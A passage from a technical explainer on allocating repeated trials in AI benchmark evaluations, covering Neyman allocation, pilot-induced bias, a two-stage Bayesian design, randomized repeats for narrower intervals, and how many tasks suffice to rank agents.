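Scheduling can also reduce the problem. Anthropic recommends running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days. If an evaluator runs every task once per day instead of running all of one task's trials together, a bad day affects only one trial of each task. Each task's trials are then closer to independent, and p_i is the average success probability over ordinary conditions. But a bad day now lowers many tasks' results at once, so the error bar on the overall score should account for how much the daily scores vary.

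## Can variance estimates from a few trials guide where to run more?

An evaluator who has run every task a few times and can run more trials may want to put them where results vary most. The statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1934 result gives the best split for estimating the average score on a fixed set of tasks, but it depends on the true within-task variances, of which the evaluator has only rough estimates.

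### Neyman allocation

Let σ_i be the within-task standard deviation, which is √(p_i(1 − p_i)) for a pass/fail task, and let n_i be the number of trials of task i. With independent trials, the variance of the benchmark score is the sum of σ_i²/n_i over all tasks, divided by N². One more trial of task i lowers its term by σ_i²/(n_i(n_i + 1)), or roughly (σ_i/n_i)². If an extra trial would help more on one task than on another, the evaluator could improve the split by moving a trial. The best split therefore makes σ_i/n_i the same on every task. With B trials in total, this gives

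n_i = B × σ_i / (σ_1 + … + σ_N)

Suppose two tasks have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 and share 12 trials. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, so Neyman allocation gives the first task ten trials and the second two. The standard error of the average score is then 8.7 points, compared with 10.4 points if each task gets six trials.

Over a whole benchmark, the variance under Neyman allocation equals the variance under equal allocation times the ratio of (average σ_i)² to the average of σ_i². The table applies this formula to benchmarks from earlier examples, assuming the evaluator knows every success probability.

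| Success probabilities | Reduction in variance compared with equal allocation |
|---|---|
| Half the tasks at 0.1, half at 0.9 | None |
| 100 short tasks at 0.9, 100 long ones at 0.5 | 6% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 7% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), as in the 160-task example | 19% |
| 60 tasks at 1, 60 at 0, 80 at 0.5 | 60% |

Varying the number of trials by task saves little when tasks differ only moderately in difficulty, because a task with a pass rate of 0.9 still has a standard deviation three-fifths as large as one with a pass rate of 0.5. The large savings come from tasks that the system almost always passes or almost always fails. If the cost of a trial also differs between tasks, as it usually does for agents, the best number of trials for task i is proportional to σ_i divided by the square root of the cost of one trial.

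### What goes wrong after a short pilot

In practice, the evaluator runs a small pilot, estimates each σ_i from it, and puts the estimates into Neyman's formula. If the pilot runs each task twice, a task with a success probability of 0.9 has an 82% chance of giving the same result both times. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns it no further trials.

Allocating trials by estimated variance can bias the benchmark score. Suppose a system has a success probability of 0.9 on each of 100 tasks, and the evaluator can run 1,000 trials. After two trials of each task, about 81 tasks have passed twice, one has failed twice and 18 have mixed results. The remaining 800 trials all go to those 18 tasks, about 44 each, because only they have an estimated variance above zero. Their pass rates end up close to 0.88, while the 81 tasks that passed twice stay at 100%. The average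 pass rate is about 97%, seven points above the true value. Running ten trials of every task would have given an unbiased score with a standard error of about one point.

The pilot results also can't show whether moving trials between tasks is worthwhile. In the earlier 200-task example, two very different systems had the same expected counts after two trials per task. Equal allocation is already best for the system with success probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11, but Neyman allocation could remove 60% of the variance for the other system, shown in the last row of the table.

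Jo and Wilson (2026) describe a procedure with this weakness in an appendix to *Position*, which argues that evaluators should define capability before they measure it. The evaluator asks each question a fixed number of times, calculates the sample standard deviation of its scores, and divides the remaining trials among the questions in proportion to their standard deviations. Each trial uses a different phrasing of the question because Jo and Wilson are mainly concerned with models' sensitivity to wording. The procedure sets no minimum number of further trials, and if no question's scores vary in the pilot, the formula divides by zero. Jo and Wilson report no test of the procedure.

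### When equal allocation is safer

*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) studies the same problem in experiments with a treated group and a control group. A pilot estimates the standard deviation of outcomes in each group, and the main experiment then assigns more people to the group whose outcomes vary more. The paper compares this allocation with an equal split.

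With 20 people in the pilot and bell-shaped outcomes, the equal split was better when the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, that range narrowed to 0.81 to 1.23. For a strongly skewed distribution, the ranges were wider, at 0.49 to 2.22 with 20 people and 0.64 to 1.61 with 50, because extreme values make the pilot's estimates less reliable.

The losses were often small. When the two groups had the same standard deviation, using a 20-person pilot raised the squared error by 2.9% for bell-shaped outcomes, about 17% for skewed ones and 26% for the heaviest-tailed distribution Cai and Rafi tried. With two groups, Neyman allocation can at best halve the variance, but across all possible distributions there is no limit to how much a misleading pilot can increase it. Cai and Rafi also looked at ten completed economics experiments. In nine, the groups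 were mostly too similar for a small pilot to help. In the tenth, some outcomes differed a lot between groups but had such heavy tails that a useful pilot would have needed hundreds of people.

These ranges don't carry over exactly to pass/fail tasks, but they suggest where reallocating trials is risky. For success probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, the standard deviation only varies from 0.4 to 0.5, a ratio of at most 1.25. Moving trials among such tasks based on a short pilot is therefore likely to do more harm than good. The gains from reallocating come from tasks with success probabilities near 0 or 1, where rare successes or failures act like heavy tails. A task with a success probability of 0.9 has an excess kurtosis of 5.1, compared with zero for a normal distribution.

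Cai and Rafi tested several ways to move the split suggested by the pilot closer to equal. The best in their simulations raises the ratio of the estimated standard deviations to a power between 0 and 1. This doesn't help a task whose estimate is zero, since zero to any positive power is zero. Their basic rule splits trials equally if either group shows no variation in the pilot. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks and a few trials of each, at least one task will almost always show no variation, so that rule would almost always allocate trials equally. Reallocating trials among many tasks requires a better estimate for those that show no variation.

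### A two-stage design with borrowed variance estimates

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* gets those guesses by borrowing from other tasks. It estimates the average score on a fixed benchmark in five steps:

1. Before testing, choose the pilot size and the weight that the pilot will have in the final score, using only the number of tasks and the budget.
2. Run the pilot, with the same number of trials for every task.
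3. Fit a fully Bayesian beta-binomial model to all the pilot counts and calculate each task's expected variance.
4. Give every task one new trial, then assign the rest one at a time to the task where the next trial would reduce the expected variance most.
5. Calculate the average score separately for the pilot and for the new trials, and combine the two with the weight chosen at the start.

The expected variance in step 3 is never zero. In the 160-task example, a task that passed all three pilot trials would get about two-thirds as many new trials as one with mixed results, instead of none.

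The rules about new trials and fixed weights remove the bias. The pilot average is unbiased because every task gets the same number of trials. The number of new trials per task is set once the pilot ends, and the pilot results don't affect the new ones, so each task's new pass rate is correct on average, whether it comes from one trial or forty. A weighted average of two unbiased scores is also unbiased if the weight is fixed in advance. If the evaluator gave the pilot more weight whenever its results looked steady, lucky runs of passes would count for more, and the bias would return. A badly chosen prior makes the design less efficient but doesn't bias the score.

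With a budget of eight trials per task, the design uses four in the pilot and gives the pilot a weight of about 0.48. With a budget of 64, it uses 16 or 17 in the pilot and gives it a weight of 0.22 to 0.24.

The researchers tested the method on 107 pairings of a Qwen model with a set of mathematics, science or programming problems. Each set had 19 to 100 problems, and the researchers took each problem's success probability from 1,024 recorded responses. The table shows the average reduction in variance compared with equal allocation at the same total number of trials.

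| Average trials per task | Success probabilities known | Each task's pilot variance alone | Fixed prior, no borrowing | Borrowed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59% | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| 16 | 60% | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| 32 | 61% | 8% | 26% | 27% |
| 64 | 61% | 9% | 33% | 34% |

Allocating trials by each task's pilot variance alone captured very little of the possible gain, even with the pilot size and weight chosen with hindsight. The best version spent six of every eight trials on the pilot, so it was already close to equal allocation. Most of the improvement over this method came from using any prior at all, which prevents false estimates of zero variance. Learning the prior from the other tasks added only one to two percentage points over a fixed prior, although the fixed prior was also tuned with hindsight.

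The researchers also adapted a method called TS-Neyman, which came within two percentage points of their own method at every budget. But TS-Neyman needs each trial's result before it can choose the next trial, and its score can be biased.

With eight trials per task, the two-stage design's 13% lower variance makes the error bar only about 7% narrower. The design also takes longer, because the final allocation depends on the slowest pilot trial. Waiting for the pilot to finish made the evaluation 34% slower than equal allocation. Starting likely follow-up trials early and discarding any that proved unnecessary reduced the slowdown to 11%. Equal allocation with enough extra trials to reach roughly the same precision took only 4% longer, so it was the better choice at this budget. At 16 trials per task, the two-stage design took 3% longer and the enlarged equal allocation took 14% longer. These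 times exclude scoring, which can be slow for agents.

The design can also do worse than equal allocation. For one model on a set of 100 mathematics problems, the design's variance was 2.4% higher at 16 trials per task. Almost all the success probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, and allocating trials with perfect knowledge of them would have cut the variance by about 23%, but the pilot was too short to rank the tasks correctly. The tests also assumed that trials were independent. If conditions are temporarily worse during the pilot, its results misdirect the later trials, and the final score combines results from two different sets of conditions.

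An evaluator who uses this design still needs an error bar. Putting the pilot variances into the usual formula makes the error bar too small, because the tasks whose variances came out too low by chance also get few new trials. Running at least two new trials of every task would solve this by providing a fresh variance estimate for each. But with a budget of eight trials per task and four used in the pilot, that would leave an average of only two per task to allocate based on the pilot.

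### Random repeats for a narrower interval

Extra trials can also help the evaluator estimate how large the error bar should be, even if the evaluator doesn't know which tasks vary most. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, where the evaluator can do only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. Before seeing any results, the evaluator randomly picks one run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks. After the runs, the evaluator counts how many of the 220 pairs disagree.

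With no repeats and a score near 50%, the evaluator could only assume the maximum variance of 0.25, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the 880 tasks. The repeats let the evaluator estimate the variance instead. With five planned runs, the average variance among a task's runs is 0.4 times the disagreement rate. If 22 of the 220 pairs disagree, the estimated variance is 0.04, and the standard error falls to about 0.7 points.

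Cheng and colleagues build a 95% interval from the score and the number of disagreements. It covers the average of the 4,400 planned runs at least 95% of the time, even if the runs are not independent, because this guarantee depends only on choosing runs at random. They tested the interval on recorded results for 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. For 15 of them, it was narrower on average than an interval from 1,100 runs drawn at random from all 4,400, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

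Part of that gain doesn't come from the repeats. A random draw of 1,100 runs misses about a quarter of the tasks entirely, so differences in task difficulty add to its error. A better test of the repeats is to compare the interval with one built from the same runs that ignores the disagreements. Using the disagreements made the interval 57% narrower at the median.

The method did much worse in other settings. When a run could include up to two agent attempts, the method gave a narrower interval than random sampling in only 6 of 144 comparisons. When a run could include up to 1,000 responses, it did so in 27 of 528. On LiveCodeBench, skipping some tasks to allow more repeats made the intervals about 30% wider than those from random sampling in the typical configuration.

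The guarantee applies only to the planned runs. Cheng and colleagues widen the interval to cover the system's average success probability on the same tasks, assuming the planned runs are independent. With 4,400 runs and an additional 5% chance of error, this adds about two percentage points on each side.

### More trials or more tasks

Neyman allocation minimizes the variance of the average score on a fixed set of tasks. Other goals require a different allocation of trials.

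| Target | Where extra trials should go |
|---|---|
| Average score on these tasks | To these tasks, in proportion to their standard deviations |
| The same precision for every task's pass rate | To these tasks, in proportion to their variances |
| Reliability on one important task | To that task |
| Average score over the population of tasks | To new tasks, if suitable ones are available |

The last row follows from the variance of the score for the population of tasks, τ²/N + W/B, where W is the average within-task variance and B is the total number of trials. For a fixed B, adding tasks lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If new tasks cost nothing to create, one trial per task is best. If creating a task costs as much as k trials, the best number of trials per task is √(kW/τ²). In the half-and-half example, where W is 0.09 and τ² is 0.16, the best number is three if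 creating a task costs as much as 16 trials.

With four trials per task in the same example, trial noise makes up 12% of the population variance, so even removing a third of that noise would reduce the total by only 4%.

When a dataset is too large to run in full, Jo and Wilson recommend running as many questions as the budget allows, with at least three trials each. The three trials are for estimating how much wording matters, but they consider the number of questions the main influence on precision. An evaluator who also needs the average within-task variance can compromise by repeating only a random subset of tasks, as Cheng and colleagues do, which takes fewer trials.

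Sometimes the evaluator only wants to know which of two agents would win on the full benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results for pairs of agents, revealing a growing share of the tasks in random order. At each point, a decision rule could declare one agent ahead, declare it not ahead, or leave the comparison unresolved. Huang called a share of tasks sufficient if the rule made few wrong decisions, covered every group of tasks, and left at most 25% of comparisons unresolved.

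| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed to tell which agent is ahead |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Not reached at 95% |

On SWE-bench Verified, using a quarter of the tasks produced few wrong decisions, but only because the rule left 94% of comparisons unresolved. The share of tasks needed also depends on the required lead. On SWE-bench Lite, 55% of the tasks were enough to tell whether an agent was more than 5 points ahead, and 35% were enough for a 10-point lead. Part of the difficulty came from requiring each software repository to appear roughly in proportion to its size. When Huang allowed one task fewer per repository, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to tell which agent was ahead.

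Huang also tried choosing tasks by Neyman's rule, taking more from repositories where the difference between the two agents varied most. With this rule too, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough. But the variances came from the completed results, which an evaluator partway through a benchmark wouldn't have. The test therefore shows how much good variance estimates could save, but not whether estimates from a pilot would save as much. Choosing the cheapest tasks first clearly failed. On tau-bench, a quarter of the tasks cost only 12% of the full price but never covered the groups properly, and the partial results missed four of the five cases in which one agent was more than 5 points ahead.

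The replay treats the completed benchmark as the right answer, although each agent's recorded result on a task could have gone the other way. Bjarnason and colleagues saw one agent's score vary by about 1.5 points between runs. When two agents are closer than that, running the last 10% of the tasks mostly reproduces the chance results of one run, and only repeated trials can show which agent is better on those tasks.
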